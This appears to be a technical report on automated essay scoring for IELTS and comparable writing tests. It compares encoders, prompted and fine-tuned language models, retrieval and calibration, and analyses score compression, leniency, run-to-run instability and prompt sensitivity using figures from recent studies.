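Extra training on learners' English does not reliably improve scoring. In *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring*, Nguyen (2026) trained encoders on a set of 710 Kaggle essays, keeping 15% of them (about 107) for the final test. BERT reached a QWK of 0.71 and an RMSE of 0.63. Nguyen then trained the same encoders on a corpus of 45 million words by learners before training them on the IELTS essays. BERT's QWK fell slightly to 0.69, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.66 to 0.49. Only DistilBERT improved, and not on every statistic. *IELTS Writing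 Revision Platform with Automated Essay Scoring and Adaptive Feedback* (2025) uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in a practice tool. Nguyen says one likely reason for the results is that beginners wrote much of the corpus. With so few test essays, small differences between models mean little.

### Large language models that follow instructions

A large language model (LLM) can score an essay without any training on scored essays. The developer sends it a text containing the rubric, the question, the essay and a request for a score in a fixed format. The model then generates a reply that includes the score, one token at a time, by computing a probability for every possible next token and adding one of them to the text.

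For the sample essay, the developer might give the model the IELTS band descriptors and ask for a band and a one-sentence comment. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 55% to "6", 30% to "5", and the rest to the other bands. If the developer has set it always to choose the most probable token, the output is 6, perhaps followed by a comment that the position is clear but the support is thin. Changing "poor" to "excellent" in the essay could lower the probability of a 6, because the probabilities depend on how the sentences relate to one another. This dependence is the model's main advantage over a formula based on counts.

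The comment needs more caution. If the model gives the score first, the comment cannot have influenced it. The model has produced a plausible sentence to follow a 6, which may or may not reflect what led to the 6. Some models generate reasoning before they answer. This can affect the score, but it does not guarantee that the comment gives the real reason.

Developers often add a few scored essays to the instructions to show the model what each band looks like. Manakina and Bogdanov tested this in *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026), using the Kaggle IELTS essays and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. They also compared scoring the overall band in one step with scoring the four criteria separately and then calculating the band from those scores.

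| Instructions | MAE (bands) | Cost per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Four criteria, with examples | 0.85 | $1.10 |
| One step, with examples | 1.00 | $0.30 |
| One step, no examples | 1.45 | $0.20 |
| Four criteria, no examples | 1.55 | $0.40 |

Examples reduced the error by about half a band or more. The figures are rough because the experiment sent most essays to whichever instructions were doing best. Of the 500 essays, 332 went to the version in the top row and 45 to 67 went to each of the others. The model did slightly worse when the instructions included detailed descriptions of the criteria. Even the best version, with a QWK of about 0.55, was much too inaccurate for a candidate near a cut score.

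It is also doubtful whether an LLM's four criterion scores are separate judgements. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined 25 fairly small open models using responses from BESTEP, an English test for university students in Taiwan. They copied good responses and made each copy worse on a single criterion, such as grammar. They compared a model's internal numbers for the two versions to find a "direction" associated with that criterion, then pushed the numbers in that direction while the model was scoring.

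If the models judged each criterion separately, pushing on grammar should affect the score of a response with damaged grammar much more than pushing on vocabulary would, but the difference was only about 2% of the effect. A candidate who receives 6 for all four criteria from such a model may be seeing one overall judgement repeated four times. Human raters also often let a general impression influence their separate marks. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so large commercial models may behave differently.

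Duolingo's design limits this problem. Huang and colleagues explain that it divides writing ability into parts and lets any feature derived from an LLM affect only one of them. Duolingo can then measure how much that feature contributes to the final score.

### Large language models trained on scored essays

Fine-tuning takes an LLM that can already write comments and trains it on scored essays. Each training example contains an instruction, an essay and the desired output, such as a band score of 6.5 and a comment. Training adjusts the model to make the desired output more probable.

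Adjusting every number in a large model is expensive, so developers commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each large grid of numbers W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner grids, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, it contains 16 million numbers. If B is 4,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,000, training adjusts only the 128,000 numbers in B and A. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) reports that a version of Google's Gemma 3 adapted in this way reached a QWK of 0.70 on TOEFL essays after training on only 480 essays.

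A fine-tuned model gives a score and comments in the style of its training examples, even if those examples are poor. If a program wrote the comments in the training set, the model learns to imitate that program rather than an examiner.

### Adding similar essays or people's preferences

In retrieval, the program searches a collection of scored essays for those most similar to the new one and adds them, with their bands, to the model's instructions. For the sample essay, it might find one on tuition fees with a band of 5.5 and another with 7.0. These examples give the model relevant comparisons, but some may be unhelpful because essays on the same topic can differ greatly in quality. If the collection contains a copy of the essay being scored, the model may repeat the known band, and a test would then overstate the system's accuracy.

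In preference training, people compare two outputs for the same essay and choose the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to make the preferred output more likely and the other less likely. When the aim is better feedback, people usually compare the comments rather than the bands, and there is then little reason to expect the training to make scores more accurate.

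### A comparison of methods on IELTS essays

*From Prompting to Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on IELTS Task 2. The study used 9,833 essays for training and 495 for testing, mostly from the Hugging Face collection. The test essays had an average band of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The table shows some of the results, with R² calculated from the RMSE and that standard deviation.

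| Method | Model | RMSE | MAE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.20 | −0.85 |
| Retrieval, no fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning by criterion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning by criterion, with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning, preference training and retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

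The paper's headline result, an "accuracy" of 99% for fine-tuning by criterion with retrieval, is much more impressive. But "accuracy" here must mean something looser than giving an essay exactly the right band, perhaps agreement within some distance. If 99% of the 495 essays had received exactly the right band, only about five would be wrong. Even if each of those were nine bands out, the MAE would be 0.09, whereas the paper reports 0.62.

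The paper does not report QWK. If the best-known configuration (RMSE 0.87) produced scores with the same average and spread as the human scores, its QWK would be about 0.69. That is close to Nguyen's result with BERT on the Kaggle essays, at a fraction of the size, though the two results come from different essays.

The results have more serious problems. Eight of the 22 rows in the main table, for RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, repeat figures that Qiu and colleagues published in 2024, with the correlations relabelled as accuracy. The two GPT-2 rows match results that Qiu and colleagues reported for RoBERTa. In all eight rows the MAE is 0.7 times the RMSE, apart from rounding, which would be very unlikely if researchers had measured the two separately. Another row, for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, has an MAE of 1.02 and an RMSE of 0.94, although an MAE cannot exceed the RMSE for the same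 scores.

The eight copied rows are not new evidence, so the comparison cannot reliably show whether encoders are better or worse than LLMs. The other 14 rows suggest that retrieval and fine-tuning work better together than separately, which is plausible, but another team would need to confirm it. Six of those rows have a larger RMSE than a program that gave every essay 5.5. On the assumptions used earlier, even the paper's best MAE, around 0.6, would mean a wrong result for more than a third of candidates right beside a cut score.

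Another weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than examiners, produced the criterion scores. Nguyen and colleagues gave it each essay's overall band and asked for four scores that averaged close to that band. A model trained on these scores learns how Gemini divides up a known band, which may have little to do with how an examiner would judge the essay's grammar or vocabulary.

Training needed only one graphics processor, of a type introduced in 2018. Training an encoder took 3.2 hours, fine-tuning an LLM took about 7 hours, and fine-tuning followed by preference training took 9.5 hours. A small company would probably find it harder to get trustworthy examiner scores than to pay for the training.

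### Agreement across 65 studies

Li and colleagues found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97 in studies published between January 2022 and August 2025. Most were above 0.30, but many fell short of 0.70, a common benchmark for official use. The researchers did not calculate an overall average because the studies differed too much.

Results varied almost as much within some studies as between them. In one, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays. A provider could therefore find research to support almost any claim about how well LLMs agree with examiners, sometimes in a single paper.

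Li and colleagues suggest several causes. The writers ranged from primary pupils to postgraduates and wrote in seven languages. The models differed in ability, and only some had examples or detailed rubrics. Human scores were more reliable in some studies than in others. Some researchers published only their best result, while others gave an average or the full range. Agreement tended to be higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and with standard research collections than with classroom essays. But few studies changed one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

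The synthesis mainly covers older models. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, compared with five for Claude and three for Gemini. Research on IELTS from that period had mixed results too. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored essays 0.71 standard deviations lower than IELTS examiners did. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with the human scores, so it put essays in roughly the right order, but it often gave them the wrong band, with an RMSE of more than one band.

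### Results with models from 2026

Rangel and Davalos provide the most useful evidence on newer models. They gave 22 LLMs the same rubric and instructions, without scored examples, and tested them on argumentative essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 16. Human raters had scored the essays on a scale of 1 to 6. The 18 open models, which anyone can download, scored 1,000 essays each, but the four commercial Claude models scored only 50.

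| Scorer | Essays | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,000 | 0.58 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,000 | 0.47 |

Two human raters agreed at 0.745, so the best Claude models look about as good as a person. But with only 50 essays, the 95% range for Fable 5.1 is 0.59 to 0.85. The open model MiniMax M2.7 reached 0.61 on the same essays, and its range overlaps with Fable's. The strongest commercial models are probably better than the open ones, but this experiment is too small to show by how much.

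Among the open models, newer versions and larger models were not reliably better. GLM-5.3 did worse than GLM-5.2. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), agreed better with the human raters than DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. Gemma cost about $0.29 per 1,000 essays, while the most expensive open model, Kimi K2.6, cost $7.20 and had a QWK of only 0.49.

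A formula that used only essay length agreed with human scores better than any of the open models did. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to work out which lengths went with which scores, then scored the other essays by length, with a QWK of 0.69. The comparison somewhat favours length, because the LLMs had seen no scored essays. But when the researchers used the same 100 essays to adjust the average score of the three best LLMs, the QWK was still only 0.62.

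Combining the two worked best. In one run, the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × average LLM score + 1.39 × ln(words)

where ln is the natural logarithm. All three LLMs gave one 610-word essay a 3. The formula turned this into 3.68, and since values between 3.43 and 4.08 counted as a 4 in that run, the essay's final score was 4. The human score was 5, so the formula had corrected half of the error. Over many runs with 100 scored essays, this method reached an average QWK of 0.76, slightly above the agreement between two people.

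Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature when scores have serious consequences, because it can reward padding. Length would probably also be less useful for IELTS, where most candidates aim for a little over the minimum, than for school essays, which may run from a few lines to several pages. It is more useful for checking providers' claims. A provider whose LLM agrees with examiners at 0.65 should be able to show what agreement length alone would achieve on the same essays.

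None of these figures comes from IELTS essays. The IELTS experiments described above used models from 2025 or earlier, such as Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. A practice tool that now runs on Fable or Opus may well be more accurate than those models, but its provider would have to test it on IELTS essays to know.

### Who scored the public IELTS essays

Such a test needs IELTS essays with reliable scores, and it is unclear whether the public collections have them. Manakina and Bogdanov state that qualified IELTS examiners gave the Kaggle essays their official bands, and Qiu and colleagues call the scores in both collections official. Neither paper shows where the essays came from, who marked them or how many people marked each one.

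The official Writing band combines both tasks, so it does not show the score for the Task 2 essay alone. The Kaggle scores can be official only if someone had access to the examiners' marks for each task. Otherwise, a teacher or an examiner may have scored the essays outside the test, or someone may have attached the candidate's whole Writing band to a single essay. Some essays may also come from practice books, which often print sample answers with a band and comments. These scores could be sensible, but candidates would not consider them official results.

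Researchers report different numbers of essays from the Kaggle collection. Manakina and Bogdanov count 787 for Task 2, while Qiu and colleagues used 711 and Nguyen had 710 after removing duplicates and faulty entries.

The Hugging Face collection is larger, at 10,324 essays, but raises more doubts. Nguyen and colleagues found that an earlier Gemini model had produced its criterion evaluations and that some of these did not fit the overall bands, but they do not establish who gave the overall bands. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, adding more than 9,000 Hugging Face essays to the Kaggle training set lowered the correlation on the Kaggle test essays from 0.73 to 0.65. They attribute the poor results between the two collections to the different essay questions, which is surely part of the explanation. But extra essays scored by the same kind of examiner to the same standard should have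 helped, or at least done no harm, so the scorers of the two collections may well have used different standards.

The dataset *ielts synthetic* contains artificial IELTS-style essays, each with a target band. These essays may be useful for checking that software runs, but reproducing their bands does not show that a tool agrees with an examiner about a real candidate's writing.

Public essays may also have been in an LLM's training data. TasfiaS's *D_Ielts_Writing_Dataset*, on Hugging Face, contains essays as plain text beside their overall scores and a column of examiner comments. A model trained on this file could have partly memorized the scores. *S-GRADES* (2026), a benchmark that includes 491 IELTS Task 2 essays in its test set, keeps the test scores on a private server, but this offers limited protection if the original essays and scores are already public. Memorization does not seem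 to have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash much, since its error on the Kaggle essays was so large, but it might help newer models. Rangel and Davalos could not rule out the same problem with their American essays.

Restricting access reduces this risk. The licence for Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *The Write & Improve Corpus 2024* (2024), a collection of essays by learners of English, forbids users from reposting the essays on sites such as Hugging Face or sending them to a commercial LLM that would keep them for training. The essays are labelled with Common European Framework levels rather than IELTS bands, so the corpus cannot replace a set of IELTS essays with documented examiner scores.

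## Why strong essays tend to be scored too low

Scoring programs tend to give marks too close to the middle of the scale, so weak essays score too high and strong essays too low. Researchers have found this tendency, called score compression, in rule-based programs, encoders and large language models (LLMs). It persisted through three versions of one IELTS practice tool.

### Three versions of one practice tool

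*IELTS Writing Revision Platform with Automated Essay Scoring and Adaptive Feedback*, by Titas Ramancauskas and Kotryna Ramancauske, describes a tool whose first version scored essays by rules, with separate checks for grammar, vocabulary and the other IELTS criteria. On 100 scored essays from the Kaggle collection, its mean absolute error was 1.27 bands. Its R² was slightly below zero, so giving every essay the average band would have fit the human bands slightly better. Human raters gave the essays bands from 5.0 to 9.0, but the tool's scores clustered between 6.0 and 6.5.

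For the second version, the developers replaced the grammar checker, measured how sophisticated the vocabulary was instead of counting academic words, and made the penalty for essays under 250 words more gradual. The MAE fell only to 1.14, and essays at 7.5 or above still scored too low.

The third version used DistilBERT, a small encoder, with a regression layer that also received measured features such as word count and sentence length. The developers trained it on 1,200 essays and tested it on 300 others.

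| | First rules | Revised rules | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test essays | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| MAE (bands) | 1.27 | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| R² | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.35 |
| Within half a band | 47% | 60% | 45% |

DistilBERT's average error was much smaller than that of the revised rules, yet fewer of its scores were within half a band. This may be partly because the two were tested on different essays. The revised rules also had more scores within half a band because they kept their scores near the middle, which helped the constant program described earlier in the same way.

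The revised rules must have been very inaccurate for essays away from the middle of the scale. If 60 of the 100 scores were within half a band and the MAE was still 1.14, the other 40 were wrong by at least 2.1 bands on average. No essay was below 5.0 and most predictions were between 5.5 and 7.0, so nearly all errors that large must have been on essays near the top. Either the sample contained an unusual number of very strong essays, or one of the published figures is wrong.

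DistilBERT was also handicapped because the developers cut each essay off after 256 tokens, which is probably around 200 to 220 words. The Task 2 minimum is 250 words, so the model would miss the conclusion of many essays, and more than a third of a 350-word essay. If stronger candidates write more, it misses more of their work. The effect on the published results was probably smaller, because the 1,500 essays presumably included Task 1 answers, which are shorter. The Kaggle collection has only about half that many essays for Task 2.

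### Testing the claim of no systematic bias

Ramancauskas and Ramancauske acknowledge "mild underprediction" at bands 7.5 to 9.0, but they also say that the test results show no systematic bias and that the scores vary about as much as the real bands. Their own figures allow a check. Let k be the spread of the machine's scores divided by the spread of the human scores (sₘ ÷ sₑ), and let b be the standardised mean difference. The formulas given earlier for R² and the correlation r then combine into

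R² = r² − (k − r)² − b²

On the test essays, r was 0.601, so r² is 0.361, while R² was 0.354. The two squared terms, b² and (k − r)², therefore add up to about 0.007, so neither b nor k − r can exceed about 0.085 in absolute value.

The claim is right about the average, because the machine's average score was within a tenth of a standard deviation of the human average. But k must lie between 0.52 and 0.69, so the machine's scores had only about half to two thirds of the real spread. The errors at the two ends cancel out in the average, as they did for the narrow program earlier.

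The published medians don't fit this picture very well. The median prediction on the test essays was 5.98, about half a band below the median human band of 6.49. Since the averages are almost equal, a gap that large is possible only if the predictions are very skewed. The medians may come from a different run of the model.

### Why training for accuracy compresses scores

Suppose a program can't distinguish between ten essays because they have similar vocabulary, length and error rates. Examiners have given them 6, 6.5, 6.5, 7, 7, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 8 and 8.5. The program has to give all ten the same score, and because it is trained to minimise squared error, that score is their average, 7.2. The essay that examiners gave 8.5 is therefore scored 1.3 bands too low.

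The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let m be the average human band of all essays that look the same to the program, and let e be an essay's own human band. For any value of m, the differences e − m average zero, so they have no correlation with m. The covariance of m and e is then simply the variance of m, and it follows that

- R² = var(m) ÷ var(e) = r²
- slope of m against e = cov(m, e) ÷ var(e) = var(m) ÷ var(e) = R²

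The slope is how much the machine's score rises, on average, when the human band rises by one. For essays at human band y, in a collection with average E,

average machine score = E + R² × (y − E)

With a correlation of 0.6, R² is 0.36, so the program keeps only 36% of an essay's distance from the average. If the average is 6.5, essays at 8.5 get about 7.2 (6.5 + 0.36 × 2), and essays at 5.0 get about 6.0. The 36% is exact if the scores follow a bell curve and approximate otherwise.

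For a program that doesn't predict the average perfectly, the slope is r × k, so the DistilBERT version's slope was between 0.31 and 0.41. If we assume the same average of 6.5 and ignore the version's small overall bias, it would give essays at 8.5 a score between 7.1 and 7.3.

A program can be right on average about the essays it scores 7.2 and still underrate nearly every essay that deserves 8.5, because the first group is defined by the program's score and the second by the human band. Suppose human bands have a standard deviation of 1. Among essays the program scores 7.2, the average human band is 7.2, and fewer than one in ten essays have a human band of 8.5 or above. But among essays with a human band of 8.5, the program scores about 98% at 8.0 or lower, and 87% at 7.5 or lower.

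To find compression, a provider has to group the essays by human band and average the machine scores in each group. Averaging the human bands of all the essays that the machine scored around 7.2 will not reveal it.

### What keeps the correlation low

If the correlation were 0.95, essays at 8.5 would get 8.3 on average, and few people would complain. Several things keep the correlation lower, and some affect strong essays in particular.

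Many measurable features stop changing before the top of the scale. In the invented formula used earlier, correcting every error would raise the sample essay from 5.99 to about 7.2, and accuracy could then improve no further. To reach 8.5, the candidate would have to write about 166 more words or use longer words. Excellent essays more often differ from good ones in how fully they develop an argument, which such features hardly measure.

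Strong essays are also rare, so a scoring program has few examples to learn from. Of the 1,000 American school essays that Rangel and Davalos used, 62 had a human score of 5 and only 10 had the top score of 6. The test set in *Specialists or Generalists?* (Idowu and Almasoud, 2026) had only three essays at 6, too few to draw conclusions from. Without scored examples in the instructions, the study's two LLM systems gave the right score to only 7.7% and 11.5% of the essays scored 5 by humans, often giving them a 3 or 4 instead. One system combined several specialised LLM agents and capped the overall score if any agent found a serious weakness. This caught weak essays, but it could also lower the score of a strong essay with one flaw.

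Error in the human scores also makes strong essays look underscored. Essays that one examiner has marked 8.5 include more that were marked too high than too low, because more essays fall below 8.5 than above it. If the reliability of one examiner is 0.8, a perfect machine would correct for this and give these essays 6.5 + 0.8 × 2, or 8.1, on average. Some of the apparent compression therefore comes from examiner error, but in the example above this is a small part. A program with a correlation of 0.6 would still give only about 7.4 to essays whose true score is 8.5.

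The wording of the criteria may matter too. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) suggest, without testing it, that an LLM has difficulty with rubrics whose top levels differ only by words such as "excellent" and "outstanding", which experienced markers learn to interpret. IELTS examiners have found similar distinctions in their own criteria hard to apply.

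### Large language models that mark generously

LLMs working only from instructions also compress scores, even though they haven't been trained to minimise error on these essays and the formula above need not apply to them. Rangel and Davalos found compression in all 18 open models they tested. Essays that people had scored 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, and essays scored 1 got 2.15. The typical model's scores were spread 62% as widely as the human scores. In Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), even a model adapted to TOEFL essays rated 27% of the high-band essays as medium.

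Stronger commercial models have the same problem. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a Cambridge-led project, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on psychology exam answers from three British universities. The sample had more than 750 essays, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026). The spread of the machine marks was 47% to 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and the university. Every model gave several points less to an essay that a person had marked 75 out of 100, and several points more to an essay marked 50.

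An August 2026 news report in Times Higher Education, *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, seemed to show the opposite. It covered the study by Kay and colleagues, in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 first-year bioscience essays against seven criteria. The human average was 66.1 out of 100. ChatGPT's average was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and instructions, by up to 7.3 points.

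Kay and colleagues estimated that the LLMs would give an essay about 13 points less than the human marker if its human mark was 80, and about 16 points more if its human mark was 50. In their model, a one-point rise in the human mark raised the LLM mark by only 0.04 points, so the LLMs hardly separated strong essays from weak ones. However, each essay had only one human marker, and errors in those marks would also flatten the relationship. The two ChatGPT versions date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

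Leniency and compression can occur together because they are separate properties. Suppose a program's scores rise by b for each extra human band, with b below 1, and they agree with the human scores on average at some crossover band c:

average machine score = c + b × (y − c)

Essays above the crossover, c, score too low, and essays below it score too high. For example, suppose two IELTS scoring programs both have b = 0.4. If c is 6.0, essays at 8.5 get 7.0 and essays at 6.0 get 6.0. If c is 8.0, essays at 8.5 get 8.2 and essays at 6.0 get 7.2. The second program would seem very generous to most candidates, but the best writers would still lose a little. Strong essays avoid being marked down only if c is at or above their level.

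Where the crossover falls depends on the model and how people use it. OpRaise found it near the middle of each university's marks, between the upper 50s and low 60s. Of the 18 models that Rangel and Davalos tested, 12 scored too low on average, and the average error ranged from 0.49 points too low to 0.28 too high on a six-point scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs score Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points. Moving to a newer version within one model family shifted the average by up to 133 points.

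The set-up also affects whether the same model marks harshly or leniently. GPT-5.1 Instant marked 3.6 points below the human average when Kay and colleagues gave it only the rubric and an essay, but 7.3 points above when they gave it the same essays one after another in a single chat.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to stretch the scores. If m is the program's prediction and E the average, the formula

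stretched score = E + (m − E) ÷ r

gives the machine's scores the same spread as the human scores. With r = 0.6 and E = 6.5, essays at 8.5 now get 7.7 on average instead of 7.2. But stretching also magnifies the program's mistakes. The average squared error rises from 1 − r², or 0.64 of the variance in human scores, to 2 × (1 − r), or 0.80. Dividing by r² instead of r would bring essays at 8.5 up to 8.5 on average, at a much higher price.

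| | No stretching | Stretched to the human spread | Stretched until essays at 8.5 average 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for essays at human band 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Average human band of essays scored 8.5 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Squared error ÷ variance | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| QWK | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The last version has a squared error above 1.00, which is what giving everyone the average score would produce. Candidates who got 8.5 from it would, on average, be band 7.2 writers.

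The middle column has the highest quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) but a larger squared error than the first. A developer who chooses the version with the best QWK will therefore tend to stretch the scores, while one who minimises squared error will leave them compressed. Which is better depends on whether it is worse to underrate strong writers or to make larger errors overall.

Reweighting makes errors on strong essays count for more during training. If the two essays at 8 and 8.5 in the group of ten similar essays count five times each, the best single score rises from 7.2 to about 7.7. That is closer to the right score for those two, but the program still can't tell the essays apart, so the essay at 6 also gets 7.7. The average squared error over the ten rises from 0.51 to 0.73.

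Collecting more high-band essays would be better, because the program could learn what distinguishes them, which would raise the correlation. Once the correlation reached about 0.87, essays at 8.5 would get at least 8.0 on average. The expense would be in finding the essays and paying several examiners to mark each one. Duplicating the few strong essays already in the collection would do no more than reweighting.

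Calibration adjusts a finished scoring program using a small set of human-scored essays. It works well when the program's scores are too high or too low by a constant amount. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could correct, and that the worst rate of wrongful fails at a cut score fell from 56% to 10%. Calibration did not remove the disagreements between LLMs about particular essays.

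Compression is harder to correct by calibration. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to set new cut-points, the values at which one score changes to the next, and then tested them on other essays.

| Method | Essays at 5 or 6 that scored 5 or 6 | Errors of two points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Best LLM, uncorrected | 9% | 6.6% |
| Best LLM with new cut-points | 53% | 19.6% |
| Average of three LLMs with new cut-points | 49% | 10.2% |
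| Three LLMs and essay length, with new cut-points | 71% | 3.2% |

A single LLM gives only whole-number scores, which leaves little room to adjust them. If it gives a 4 to most good and most excellent essays, the only way to get more 5s is to turn all the 4s into 5s. Averaging the scores of three models creates values in between, and including essay length in the calculation creates many more.

Length worked so well partly because the human raters gave longer essays much higher scores, while the LLMs' scores depended far less on length. Most of the essays that at least two thirds of the models badly underrated were long, with a median of 674 words compared with 340 in the whole sample. However, using length can reward padding. On one of the seven essay questions, length was related to score differently, and adding it made the results worse than those of an uncorrected LLM.

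Scored examples in the instructions can help. In the study by Idowu and Almasoud, examples raised the share of correct scores at level 5 to 30.8% in both systems, though most essays at that level still got the wrong score. When human marks are very unreliable, examples can hurt instead. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers barely agreed on short physics essays, with an average correlation of 0.05. Examples brought the LLMs' average score closer to the human average and narrowed the spread of their scores, but did not improve the ranking of the essays.

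Some developers tell the model how common each score is, which is likely to add to compression. *Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring*, a small study in a student journal, told two models that most passages were "Adequate" and that they should prefer this label when in doubt. Accuracy rose for both models but stayed below the 79% they would have reached by labelling every passage "Adequate".

Averaging several scores for the same essay wouldn't reduce the compression, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same mark at least 98% of the time when OpRaise repeated the test. Combining the three models didn't remove the problem either, because all three shifted marks in the same direction.

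### Candidates who only need a pass

Ramancauskas and Ramancauske consider low scores for strong essays a "less critical limitation" because most IELTS candidates want to pass rather than get a perfect score. Few people need 8.5 in Writing, but IELTS has no general pass mark, and compressing scores toward the average affects anyone whose level or required score is some way from it.

The program in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.6 and an average score of 6.5, shows the size of the effect. One candidate, a doctor, needs 7.0, and another needs 6.5, which Ramancauskas and Ramancauske describe as a common minimum for universities. The table assumes the program rounds scores to the nearest half band.

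| Level of a candidate who needs 7.0 | Chance of being told 6.5 or lower | Level of a candidate who needs 6.5 | Chance of being told 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 56% | 6.0 | 56% |
| 7.5 | 41% | 5.5 | 41% |
| 8.0 | 27% | 5.0 | 27% |

More than a quarter of doctors who write at band 8.0, a full band above what they need, would be told they aren't ready. They may pay for lessons they don't need, but they will probably pass the test. For the candidates on the right, who only want a pass, the same flaw makes scores too high. Four in ten of those at 5.5 would be told they have reached 6.5, and they may book the test while still a full band below the score they need.

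## Score changes that do not reflect the quality of the writing

A practice tool that uses an LLM may give the same essay different bands on different days, because the model's output can vary between runs and depends on its instructions and version. A formula that counts features always gives the same score for the same counts, but a writer can raise the counts without writing any better. LLMs are harder to mislead in this way, but they have other biases.

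### Running the same model again

An LLM may give the same essay different scores even when its temperature is set to 0. Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one, so at 0 it should always pick the most probable token and give an essay the same score every time. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 scripts of short physics essays six times at temperature 0. No script got the same total on all six runs. The totals for a script had a standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and some scripts varied by as much as 15.

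Other models score more consistently, including the two that OpRaise ran repeatedly. Sunkavalli had each of the 12 LLMs in the Brazilian experiment score all 977 essays three times at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, then repeated part of the scoring with 11 of them at temperature 0. This removed between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the model. A developer can therefore remove much of the instability by lowering the temperature, but a candidate cannot know whether the developer has done so.

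The usual remedy for the rest is to score each essay several times and take the average. Suppose an examiner would give an essay 7.0, and a program's scores for it vary around 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Five runs might produce 6.0, 6.5, 7.0, 6.5 and 6.5, which average 6.5. More runs will bring the average closer to 6.5, but no closer to 7.0. For k independent runs,

average squared error = bias² + (standard deviation of one run)² ÷ k

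| Runs averaged | Random variation (bands) | Bias (bands) | Typical error (bands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.51 |

Scoring an essay sixteen times costs sixteen times as much as scoring it once and reduces the typical error by only a fifth. It also makes a wrong score look more trustworthy, because the score hardly changes.

Bias was the larger problem in Sunkavalli's experiment too. On the 1,000-point scale, the variation between runs had a standard deviation of about 43 points, which averaging three runs would reduce to about 25. Averaging a single model's runs removes neither the models' lasting differences in severity, which had a standard deviation of 64 points, nor their lasting disagreements about particular essays, which had one of 59. Similarly, *iRULER* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1's scores were averaged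 over five runs on each of 640 essays by learners of English, their QWK with expert scores was 0.68 overall and only 0.52 for content. Scoring an essay twice is therefore an easy way to check that a tool's scores are stable, but not that they are accurate.

### The wording of the instructions

Two tools that run the same model can give different scores because their developers wrote different instructions. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, which Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues presented in June 2026, cites earlier research in which small changes to the rubric or to the model's assigned role shifted scores by a full grade band.

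Their own experiment tested 27 versions of the instructions on 153 British undergraduate essays, using the same three commercial models as OpRaise. Each version included the full rubric, a summary of it or no rubric. Some versions also stated how common each grade was, and some of these warned about score compression. Some asked for a mark straight away, while others asked for an analysis of the essay first.

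At one university, the best combination of model and instructions had an RMSE of 5.8 marks out of 100 and the worst had 10.9. The worst combination was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark, which would have had an RMSE of 7.0. This comparison exaggerates the effect of wording, because the best and worst results at all three universities came from different models, and part of the gap is due to the model. Corsi and colleagues also chose the best and worst combinations after seeing the results, which they acknowledge makes the gap look larger than it would be on new essays.

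The models responded to different parts of the instructions. The amount of rubric explained 57% of the variation among Gemini's 27 results but had no clear effect on GPT or Claude, whose results depended more on whether the instructions asked for analysis first. The percentages are rough because each model had only 27 results, but a developer who changes models would be unwise to assume that the old instructions will still work.

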